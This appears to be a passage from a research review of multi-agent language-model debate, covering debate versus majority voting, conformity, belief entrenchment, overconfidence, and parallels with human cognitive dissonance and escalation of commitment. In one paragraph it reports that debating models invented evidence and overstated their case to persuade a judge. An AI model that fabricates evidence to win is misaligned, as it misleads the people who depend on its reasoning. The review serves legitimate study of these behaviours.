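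A large change in an answer can bring only a small improvement. Liang and colleagues also scored how much two translations differed in wording, comparing the first with the revised one under self-reflection, and one side's with the other's in debate. The score was 19.3 for self-reflection and 49.7 for debate, but the share of translations that got the ambiguity wrong fell only from 29.0% to 24.8%.

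### A second voice with the same training

Debate may help because the negative debater is told to find a rival answer, not to defend the first one. It also receives the first answer as someone else's message, and models correct mistakes more readily in a user's message than in their own reply. The judge has no earlier answer of its own to stick to. But Liang and colleagues did not separate the effect of the new role from that of the instruction to disagree. Telling a single model to disagree with its own answer would be a useful control.

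However, a copy of the same model has the same parameters, so if the model lacks a fact or has learned a common misconception, the copy probably has the same weakness. *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares this to mental set, the psychologists' term for approaching a new problem in a habitual way. The second agent may also follow the first. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that debating agents often only polished the first agent's answer.

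Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65%, the agents reinforced each other's wrong assumptions, and in another 17%, the right answer came up but was not selected as the final answer. Li and colleagues also retested Liang and colleagues' method on seven text benchmarks, and the table gives average accuracy. In the "revision" debate, three agents read each other's answers and revise their own, with no assigned sides.

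| Model | One answer | Vote among five answers | Revision debate | Liang and colleagues' debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| InternLM3 8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

Debate with assigned sides did worse than a single answer on every model. The choice of questions may explain part of the reversal. Requiring an opponent to disagree is likely to help on puzzles where the first answer is wrong three times out of four, but where the first answer is usually right, the opponent usually has to argue for a wrong one. The judge can make this worse by favoring the opponent. In one set of 200 debates between copies of GPT-4, a GPT-4 judge chose the negative debater 124 times and the affirmative 67 times. But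 the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues' own method had also raised accuracy on ordinary school mathematics, from 70.2% to 73.8%.

### Debate against a vote

A debate produces several answers, and several answers are better than one even if nobody discusses them. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a yes/no question right on each independent attempt. The majority of three attempts is then right with probability

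0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three independent answers is right only 35.2% of the time. Voting makes the answer the model already tends to give more likely. A debate therefore shows that discussion helps only if it is more accurate than a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that it should not be expected to. In their mathematical model, an agent treats each peer's answer as one more observation. Let p be its belief in the right answer, W the weight of that belief, and n the number of answers it reads. If its peers are right with the same probability p, it expects pn of the answers to be right, and its expected new belief is

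(pW + pn) / (W + n) = p

Beliefs may swing widely in any one debate, but on average they don't change. This is the martingale property again, applied to a group. The agents in this model count answers and ignore arguments, so the model leaves out the main reason to expect debate to help, which is that a right argument persuades more than a wrong one. The result therefore can't prove that real debates are useless, but in the experiments the average accuracy of the five agents did stay roughly flat from round to round.

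With Qwen2.5 7B, a vote on the agents' first answers averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% after two rounds of debate. The whole gap comes from one set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Without that set, the two are nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. Llama 3.1 8B did about 2.5 points better with the vote even without the arithmetic. The vote also took less computation, since it needed no further rounds. Choi and colleagues then made agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 75.2%, still below the vote.

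*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting, using nine answers for each. Three agents debated for three rounds, or the same model answered nine times independently and the most common answer won. Across 23 open models and four benchmarks, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because agents had to reread each other's answers. In one comparison, debate initially scored 1.84 points below voting, almost entirely because long transcripts had left some reasoning models no room to answer. The gap fell to 0.06 points once those models had more room, so earlier studies that missed this problem may have underrated debate.

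The agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Teams of identical models overturned 42.9% of their wrong first-round majorities. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) calls for this kind of change, in which agents correct errors by exchanging reasons instead of pooling guesses. But a vote among more answers produced just as large a gain. One likely reason is that many helpful changes don't affect the group's answer, as when an agent adopts a right answer the majority already holds. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

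Other comparisons of debate and voting at equal compute find small differences. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *MADIAVE* (2025) gave GPT-4o ten calls per item to infer attributes that a source implied but did not state. Two agents debating for five rounds scored 87.91%, compared with 86.69% for voting. Five agents debating for two rounds scored 86.15%, so debate's advantage depended on how it split the ten calls between agents and rounds.

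### Making the voices differ

Copies of a model may share errors because they reason in the same way, and tests of giving them different methods have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues had one copy reason step by step, one first state the general principles involved, and one write a Python program. After two rounds on 700 competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 71.14%, four problems more than when all three copies reasoned step by step (70.57%). Llama 3 70B did slightly better when all three copies wrote programs (46.43%) than when the methods differed (45.71%). In Li and colleagues' retest, debate with mixed methods averaged below a single answer on all five text models, but it had the best average on all five models tested with images.

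Starting with varied answers looks more promising. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) picked a varied set of first answers and used the agents' stated confidence, and its methods beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six benchmarks. Assigning personalities, however, lowered accuracy in Ferreira and colleagues' tests, and three nearly identical personalities lowered it most. Teams of three different models also scored 1.04 points lower when they debated than when the same models simply voted.

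Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their models had to detect errors in GPT-4's responses, and different models often missed different errors. A pair that always settled on the right verdict when either model had it would have made 18 to 77% fewer mistakes than its better member, but it is difficult to get a debate to settle that way.

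Chen and colleagues blame the debaters' incentives. Debaters that have to win over the judge gain nothing from honesty, and in the transcripts they often invented evidence and overstated their case. Debaters that seek consensus drop disagreements that the judge needed to hear. The researchers propose instructing debaters to supply missing evidence and accept the other side's correct points instead.

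The main score, F2, is like F1 but puts more weight on finding every error than on avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o mini scored 82.2 alone. Paired with Llama 3.1 70B, it scored 56.4 in competitive debate, 85.0 in consensus-seeking debate and 86.3 in collaborative debate. A vote between the two scored 81.5, and voting among repeated answers from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. Here consensus-seeking and collaborative debate did beat voting at equal compute. By F1, which weighs the two goals equally, collaborative debate's lead over GPT-4o mini alone shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.4, so some of the gain came from flagging errors more readily.

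The gain also depended on the partner model. Over ten runs, collaborative debate with Llama raised GPT-4o mini's average F2 from 81.0 to 83.5, while debate with Mistral Small, which scored only 62.4 alone, lowered it to 79.4.

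## How debating models entrench their positions

Liang and colleagues proposed debate as a way to get a model to reconsider an answer when it couldn't do so alone. In several later experiments, debate instead left the group more committed to the answer it started with. This can happen because agents refuse to change their answers or because those who disagree give in, so the result alone doesn't show that individual agents were stubborn.

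### How the favourite gains ground

*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) studies debates about games with a provably best move. In one of them, Fibonacci Nim, a player may take at most twice as many objects as the opponent just took. The researchers asked the model for a move 20 times in the same position to estimate its probability of choosing each move, then held a three-round debate. Every move that started with a probability above 0.5 was more likely after the debate, whether or not it was the best move.

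They explain this with a model of agents that meet in pairs. If both agents propose the same move, they keep it. If only one proposes it, the move wins with a probability equal to its popularity before the debate:

p(t + 1) = p(t)² + 2 p(t) [1 − p(t)] p(0)

Here p(t) is the probability of the move after round t, and p(0) is its probability before the debate. The quality of the arguments does not appear in the formula. A move that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.65, 0.69 and then 0.74, while one that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.26. Rearranging the formula shows why 0.5 is the turning point:

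p(t + 1) − p(t) = p(t) [1 − p(t)] [2p(0) − 1]

The right-hand side is positive when p(0) is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

For the first round, the formula gives exactly the probability that a majority of three independent answers would choose the move. The favoured move can therefore become more likely, as in a simple vote, without any agent defending its answer.

The formula also works properly only for a choice between two moves. With three equally likely moves, the probabilities add up to 0.78 instead of 1 after one round. Oh and colleagues report an average error of −2.5% against their data, but positive and negative errors can cancel out in that average. They conclude that debate cannot rescue a right answer that starts below 0.5. That is too strong as a general rule, because Ferreira and colleagues tested teams of identical models on other tasks and found that they often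 overturned a wrong first-round majority.

Oh and colleagues trace the entrenchment to two causes, the model's bias before the debate and a debate in which the most popular argument wins. Their remedy, DReaMAD, addresses the bias by having the model restate the situation and write down a general strategy before it chooses a move. It then addresses the second cause by giving each debater a different prompt, written by the model itself, so that the debaters approach the problem in different ways.

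Even without debate, the first step raised the share of best moves across five models and four games by an average of 9.5 percentage points over a standard prompt and about 6.5 points over a step-by-step prompt. GPT-4o mini improved from 40% to 57%, while Qwen3-4B did not improve. To test the second step, the researchers gave both debaters either the same strategic prompt or different ones, and the debaters with different prompts won more games. Similarity between debaters seems to be part of the problem, though winning more games doesn't show that the better argument now prevailed. On common-sense questions, GPT-4o did no better with the full method (83.9%) than with ordinary debate (84.3%).

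### Following a peer or repeating oneself

To find out which way individual agents lean, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had five copies of a model answer a question, then showed each copy its own answer and one peer's. These are the same researchers who modelled debaters as counting each other's answers. For cases where the two answers differed, they defined

conformity = P(new answer = peer's previous answer | the previous answers differed)

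obstinacy = P(new answer = own previous answer | the previous answers differed)

Suppose an agent and its peer disagree on ten questions. The agent adopts the peer's answer on six, repeats its own on three and gives a third answer on one. Its conformity is 0.6 and its obstinacy is 0.3. Obstinacy includes right answers that the agent had good reason to keep, so it is not necessarily over-stubbornness.

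The gap of 0.3 could mean that the agent favours peers, or that the peer's answers were more convincing. Choi and colleagues separate the two:

conformity − obstinacy = [(a_peer − a_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / A

Here a_peer and a_own measure how strongly the agent already believed each answer, w_peer and w_own are the weights it gives each answer because of who wrote it, and A is the total weight of its beliefs after the update. When the agents are copies of one model, the difference between a_peer and a_own should average zero. Hiding who wrote each answer should remove the difference between w_peer and w_own. If hiding the authors reduced the gap in the example from 0.3 to 0.1, the labels would account for 0.2 of the original gap.

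The table shows some of the results from the first round of debate.

| Model and questions | Conformity, authors shown | Obstinacy, authors shown | Conformity, authors hidden | Obstinacy, authors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, medicine | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.512 | 0.488 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.509 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 0.543 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.549 |
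| Mistral 7B, medicine | 0.404 | 0.486 | 0.408 | 0.475 |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 0.233 | 0.535 | 0.302 | 0.459 |

Showing agents who wrote each answer pushed them towards their peers' answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Both exceptions came from Mistral 7B. On school mathematics, Mistral repeated its own answer more than twice as often as it adopted its peer's. Hiding who wrote each answer cut the gap between these rates from 30 percentage points to 16, so roughly half of it did not depend on knowing this.

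Hiding who wrote each answer didn't always produce a balance. On medical questions, Llama favoured its own answers when the labels were removed. In a published example of the anonymous prompt, the agent's own answer came first, so the order may have mattered. The prompt with labels also asked the agent to consider the other agents' opinions and provide an updated response, so some of the conformity may just come from following that request.

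Hiding who wrote each answer usually made agents more stubborn, which could be an improvement. With Qwen2.5 32B on medical questions, agents gave up a right answer after seeing a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but corrected a wrong answer after seeing a peer's right one only 14.9% less often.

### Dissenters who give way

Conformity can produce the amplification that Oh and colleagues observed, because each agent that switches to the majority answer enlarges the majority. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found signs of this in groups of three agents made up of different combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent in the group shared it. Telling the agents that they would receive a payoff for each right answer did not significantly reduce these changes.

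Ten groups of agents answered questions and then debated for two rounds. Compared with a vote on their first answers, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on general academic questions and in four on school mathematics. The largest drop was on the academic questions, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%.

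Overall, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When most first answers are right, this can happen even if agents are more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. If 80 of 100 answers are right, changing 5% of those loses four right answers, while correcting 15% of the other 20 gains only three. Still, accuracy fell in many of these groups, so debating did hurt them. Ferreira and colleagues, who tested many more models, found more changes from wrong to right, so the balance depends on the models and the task.

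Most agents that started with a wrong answer kept it. Some may have been stubborn, but others may never have seen a good correction, because their peers were often wrong too. To measure over-stubbornness, Wynn and colleagues would have to look only at cases in which a peer gave the right answer with sound reasons.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used language models to label the errors in 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, and compared these debates with 500 that ended in a right one. Agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and held on to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% and 8%. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of the debates in each group.

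Early agreement is nearly the opposite of stubbornness. Keeping a wrong framing is more like stubbornness, but a group can also do that because nobody questions the framing. Many failures appeared in the second round, when the agents first read each other's answers. This timing fits conformity, but it could also fit stubbornness, because the second round was the first time an agent could reject a peer's correction.

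Some of these labels are hard to separate from the outcome. Pitre and colleagues found a failure of recovery or correction in 94.9% of the failed debates, but any debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover in some sense. The labels for the failed debates also came from summaries of how each one failed, which may have made such errors easier to find.

In comparisons of different designs, increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger teams suppressed correct minority answers more often. Letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Evidence gives an agent a reason to change or keep its answer that doesn't depend on how many peers agree.

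Restarting is another option when a debate gets stuck. Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate*, had three agents debate programming tasks before a judge, then read all 786 logs in which the method had underperformed. In response, they changed the procedure to end a debate once it has produced a valid answer and to restart it to escape a poor line of discussion. Restarting can remove the earlier turns, much as opening a new chat does for a single model.

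### Why both sides expect to win

In a formal debate, the organisers assign the sides, so a debater that keeps arguing its case is only following instructions. But it can still judge its own chance of winning, which Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. Ten models debated six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The ratings were private except in one version of the test.

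| Debaters | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, ratings public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. In a single debate, their ratings could reasonably add up to more, because neither side has seen the other's latest speech. But across all the debates, exactly half of the debaters win, so accurate ratings must average 50%. The debaters' average rating of 83.3% is about 33 points too high, whoever judges the debates. A panel of AI judges favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, but every win for that side was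 still a loss for the other.

The rise in confidence during the debate is a separate error, because whether confidence will rise or fall should be unpredictable. The Martingale Score would not detect a rise that was the same for every debater. When the models were told that the odds were even, a little of the rise may have been a correction, since Gemini 2.0 Flash began at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%. But raising both to 50% would account for only about 2 points of the 7-point rise in the average.

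Having an assigned side may explain some of this overconfidence. A model argues for its side in three speeches, which all become part of its context. Prasad and Nguyen assigned sides in every version of the test, so they can't show how large this effect is. They cite a study in which college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, so human debaters are overconfident too.

Being assigned a side can't explain why the rise was larger in some versions than in others. When debaters were prompted to consider why their opponent could win, their average rating rose by only 3.1 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. When they were told that their opponent was highly skilled, it rose by 6.7 points. A useful control would be to have a copy of the model that had argued for neither side rate one side's chances from the same text. If its ratings also rose, advocacy would not be necessary for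 the effect.

Because these ratings are about winning rather than whether the motion is true, a model could overrate its performance and still have a balanced view of the policy. The results are therefore good evidence that debaters become overconfident when they face opposition, but only indirect evidence that they stick to wrong answers.

### A jury that could not agree

In the film *12 Angry Men*, one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a young man accused of murder. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, gave the case to twelve agents, each playing one of the film's jurors. The prompts described each juror's biases, way of speaking and main arguments, and usually the juror's first vote. The agents voted after every twelve turns. If the votes didn't change for three rounds in a row, the run ended as a hung jury, meaning without a unanimous verdict.

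Seventeen of the 18 runs ended this way. The exception was an acquittal by Llama 4 Scout in a run without assigned first votes. Each figure in the table is the average number of vote changes per run, taken over three runs.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned first votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No assigned first votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Assigned first votes and an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |

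Ersoz attributes the difference to preference training, which is supposedly heavier in GPT-4o and makes it less likely to abandon a position. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Ersoz did not vary the training. If heavy preference training made GPT-4o rigid in general, it should not have deferred so readily to the adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

The characters probably account for some of the rigidity, and removing the assigned votes left their biases and arguments in place.

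A hung jury is also a poor measure of how stubborn jurors are, because one holdout is enough to prevent a verdict. When told to be open-minded, Llama's jurors changed six votes per run on average but still never reached a verdict. The agent playing the film's lone dissenter kept raising doubts in every run. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run, so the dissenter can have persuaded very few of them.

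### Opinions tied to a starting point

Mathematical models of opinion show how an agent that won't move can block agreement without persuading anyone. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, compare several such models with real debates. In the simplest, the DeGroot model, an agent moves part of the way towards its neighbour's opinion in each round. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull back towards the agent's own starting opinion:

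x(k + 1) = λ {x(k) + ε [y(k) − x(k)]} + (1 − λ) x(0)

Here x(k) is the probability the agent gives to an answer after round k, and y(k) is the probability its neighbour gives it. ε sets how far the agent moves towards its neighbour, and λ sets how open it is to influence. If λ is 1, the pull disappears and the formula becomes the DeGroot model.

Suppose an agent starts at 0.8, its neighbour never moves from 0.2, and ε is 0.5. If λ is 1, the agent halves its distance from the neighbour in every round and ends up at 0.2. If λ is 0.6, the agent drops to 0.62 after one round and settles at about 0.54. An agent that never moves can therefore bring agents without an anchor into full agreement, but agents with an anchor will stop short of it. GPT-4o's juries look more like the second case.

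In both models, opinions always stay within the range where they started. In the debates that Pokharel and Dantu recorded, they often didn't. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and revised their probabilities over five rounds. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the right disease rose more than 0.10 above every agent's starting value in 77% of runs. The figure was 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers therefore propose that each agent has a hidden anchor, b:

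x(k + 1) = x(k) + α [y(k) − x(k)] + β [b − x(k)]

The second term pulls the agent towards its neighbour with strength α, and the third pulls it towards its anchor, b, with strength β. The anchor can lie anywhere, including far from the agent's first stated opinion. To test this, the researchers estimated the anchors from two runs of a case and used them to predict the changes in a third run.

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
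|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

A score of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and a score of 0 is no better than predicting the average change every time. Including the hidden anchor clearly improves the predictions only for Llama. For GPT-OSS, the Friedkin–Johnsen model did no better than plain averaging, and neither predicted the changes well, although Pokharel and Dantu describe GPT-OSS as anchored to its own first opinion. These scores are not good evidence that any of the three models held on to its first opinion.

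Llama's anchor is also hard to interpret. The researchers inferred it from the stated probabilities and did not look for it inside the model. Confidence can rise above every starting value without an anchor. For example, if two people independently move from even odds to 0.7 and then learn each other's view, Bayes' rule puts both at about 0.84. And an anchor far from the agent's first opinion would pull the agent away from that opinion rather than entrench it.

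Agents can also move away from a peer. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models with up to 9 billion parameters revised their belief in a claim after reading one peer's view:

influence = (new belief − old belief) / (peer's belief − old belief)

An influence of 0 means that the agent ignored the peer, and 1 means that it fully adopted the peer's view. If an agent at 0.60 hears from a peer at 0.80 and drops to 0.55, the influence is −0.25. The study's 73,080 exchanges included such negative values. An agent can reasonably move away from a peer whose message makes the claim less credible, so a negative value does not necessarily mean that the agent hardened against an opposing view.

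Dhayalkar then simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents that followed the measured rules. Populations based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims, and who was connected to whom made almost no difference. The main causes were the wording of the messages and a small drift in each model's beliefs. If the average belief rises by 0.01 at every step, a population that starts at 0.3 reaches certainty after 70 steps, and one that starts lower takes longer. This kind of false agreement can form even when agents don't stick to their first answers or defer to a majority. Dhayalkar adds that the share of agents that never change their beliefs should also help predict where a population ends up.

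### When agents hold out and when they follow

GPT-4o's behaviour as a juror and as the recipient of advice suggests that whether a model keeps its position depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. As a juror, GPT-4o had a character to play, arguments to make and no peer with a known record of being right. In the advice experiment, it had a factual question with two options and an adviser with a stated accuracy. A role or an assigned side gives an agent a reason to hold its position that is unrelated to the evidence, while an adviser with a good record gives it a reason to switch.

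An agent is more likely to conform when no other agent shares its answer, when the prompt identifies the other answer as a peer's, and when the instructions ask it to update its answer based on what others think. Ordinary multi-agent debate often combines all three, which may be why agents in these studies follow their peers more often than they resist them. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for the effect of roles, because Choi and colleagues removed the labels and measured the difference. None of these studies gave the same agents the same evidence with and without a side to defend.

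How strongly a model favours its own answers also depends on the model and the subject. In Choi and colleagues' tests, only Mistral 7B clearly favoured its own answers, most strongly on school mathematics. Wynn and colleagues tested a slightly older version of Mistral on the same set of mathematics problems and found it much less likely than Llama to give up right answers. Mistral solved only about a third of those problems on its own, so holding firm also meant keeping many wrong answers.

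## Comparison with human belief perseverance and commitment

People also hold on to answers they have given and plans they have chosen, and researchers who study language models often borrow psychologists' names for these habits. However, the habits may have different causes in models than in people. Psychologists still disagree about the causes in people, and one of their best-known experimental designs recently failed a large replication.

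### Four experiments with people

In the classic 1975 study of belief perseverance, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them false scores. They then explained that the scores had nothing to do with the students' performance. Students given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low ones. One explanation is that people think of reasons for a result when they hear it, such as a talent for reading others, and still believe those reasons after they learn the result was false. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when models labelled a draft solution as wrong and still followed its approach.

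Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and try to remove the conflict. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) repeats Festinger's example of a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous and questions the evidence instead of quitting. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a very dull task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that it was enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. Festinger's explanation was that students paid $20 had enough reason to lie, while those paid $1 reduced their discomfort by coming to like the task. The theory is relevant to stubbornness because people who come to believe what they said have less reason to take it back.

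In 1967, Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that didn't rely on discomfort. His self-perception theory holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, as an observer would. An observer might conclude that someone who praises a task for $1 probably likes it, while someone who does so for $20 may just want the money. When Bem described such experiments to outsiders, their guesses about the participants' attitudes followed the same pattern, even though the outsiders had no conflict of their own to resolve. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, a paper on how avatars influence their users, psychologists later came to apply self-perception theory to vague attitudes and dissonance theory to clear contradictions between belief and action.

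In 1976, Barry Staw studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing plan. Participants played a company executive who gave $10 million in research money to one of two divisions, learned how it had done, and then split another $20 million between the two. In other versions, someone else had made the first decision. People gave the original division the most when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Later researchers applied the idea to real projects such as the Sydney Opera House and Denver's airport. These cases show that people persist with troubled projects but, unlike Staw's experiment, can't isolate the effect of personal responsibility.

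### Does choice matter to people?

Dissonance researchers later varied choice instead of payment. In the usual design, called induced compliance, people write an essay against their own view. The researchers either remind them that they are free to decline or just tell them to write it. The theory predicts that people reminded of their choice will change their attitudes more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

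Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They based their design on a 1983 experiment with 30 participants, which had found a very large effect (a Cohen's d of 2.40). In the replication, people who wrote an essay against their own view shifted towards the essay's position more than people who wrote on a neutral topic, but the shift did not differ significantly between the high-choice and low-choice groups.

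Critics pointed out that people in the low-choice group had rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale, so perhaps they had felt free enough for dissonance to arise. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), members of the replication team replied that several earlier studies had found the effect even though their low-choice groups reported feeling freer than this. A reanalysis by critics found that people who felt freer changed their attitudes more, but this is only a correlation. People with strong views might both feel less free when writing against them and change less. Nearly all the earlier experiments that Sleegers and colleagues list had fewer than 40 people per condition, compared with over 1,200 in the replication. They do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one design, but researchers have since used that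 design on a language model.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution. They then told it to set the essay aside and give its "true perceptions" of Putin on four seven-point scales. In a first study with 50 conversations per condition, the ratings moved strongly towards the position the essay had taken, with a Cohen's d of 3.78 between the two Putin conditions.

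The second study, with 150 conversations per condition, varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice of essay. In half the conversations, the researchers demanded a particular essay. In the other half, they told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" but that they already had plenty of one kind and needed the other. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall average, with d measured against the essay on statistics.

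| Essay | Rating, no choice | Rating, choice | d, no choice | d, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| On statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | 1.37 | 1.83 |

Choice widened the gap between the two Putin essays from 1.76 to 2.32 standard deviations. About three quarters of the gap therefore appeared even without choice, although dissonance theory predicts little change in people who only follow orders. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come from the context, because text that praises Putin makes further praise more likely. They argue that the context can't explain the rest, and conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of a human self, though not consciousness.

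They also call the effects far larger than those in people, but the effect size d exaggerates the difference because it divides by the spread within each group. People bring different opinions of Putin to an experiment, while repeated runs of one model start from nearly the same opinion, so an equal shift produces a larger d in the model. The Harvard Gazette reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write the positive essay than after choosing the negative one, a substantial shift on a seven-point scale. But dissonance researchers usually compare people who had a choice with people who did not, and by that measure GPT-4o's effects were 0.98 for the positive essay and 0.25 for the negative one. Earlier meta-analyses of human experiments put the typical effect at 0.81 or 0.51.

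Lehr and colleagues tested whether the choice effect arose because GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when offered a choice. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and positivity, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result. Deference to the user is harder to rule out. A request for a positive essay could imply that the user likes Putin, and the instruction to give a true opinion may not have removed that impression.

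Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study but sometimes put a ready-made essay in the user's message. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay whether the model had written it or the user had supplied it. This makes dissonance a poor explanation of the basic shift, because a model has no action of its own to justify when the user supplies the essay. But Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiment does not explain the most interesting result, the effect of offering the model a choice. They argue that small changes in a prompt often affect models in ways people find strange. The choice and no-choice prompts did differ in other ways, since the no-choice prompt gave an order and the choice prompt explained a need and asked for help.

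Lehr and colleagues' *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) stresses that the original paper claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and presents new data to counter the criticism. According to the Harvard Gazette, the team also confirmed its result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, so the effect isn't specific to Putin.

The multi-laboratory test on people weakens the comparison. Writing the essay shifted attitudes in both people and GPT-4o, even with little choice. The extra effect of choice, which Lehr and colleagues treat as the sign of a human-like self, appeared in GPT-4o but not in the largest test on people. GPT-4o therefore resembled the textbook account of human behaviour more closely than the people in that test did. One possible reason is that its training text contains decades of reports that choice matters. The prompt was modelled on the instructions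 in those experiments, so GPT-4o may have reproduced the result they reported.

### More money for a failing division

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini, with 500 trials in each condition. The table shows how much of the second $20 million the model gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

| Result of the first investment | Model had chosen the division | A predecessor had chosen it |
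|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

o4-mini cut its losses, and did so slightly more when the failed choice was its own, the opposite of Staw's result. However, the scenario kept details of the original case, including the years 1967 and 1972. Management textbooks often discuss escalation of commitment, so the model may have identified the problem and given the answer they recommend.

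In a second study, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment and wanted to invest in the same division again. The model supported the plan in none of 500 cases when the first investment had failed, and in only 5.6% of cases when it had succeeded. The refusals after failure may therefore reflect a general tendency to reject the proposal rather than sound reasoning about past losses.

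Pairs of models seemed to behave very differently. Two agents exchanged three rounds of messages after a failed investment. They escalated their commitment in 46.2% of cases when one was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals. Barkett and colleagues conclude that discussion among peers can amplify the bias.

These rates need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper does not define how large an investment counted as escalation. It also reports the average share of money that went to one of the divisions as 0.462 for the first kind of pair and 0.992 for the second, the same digits as the escalation rates. The reported average for all pairs together is 0.487, but it should be about 0.73 because there were almost equal numbers of each kind. The study also had no condition in which someone else had made the first investment, so even correct figures could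 not show that the pairs were defending their own choice.

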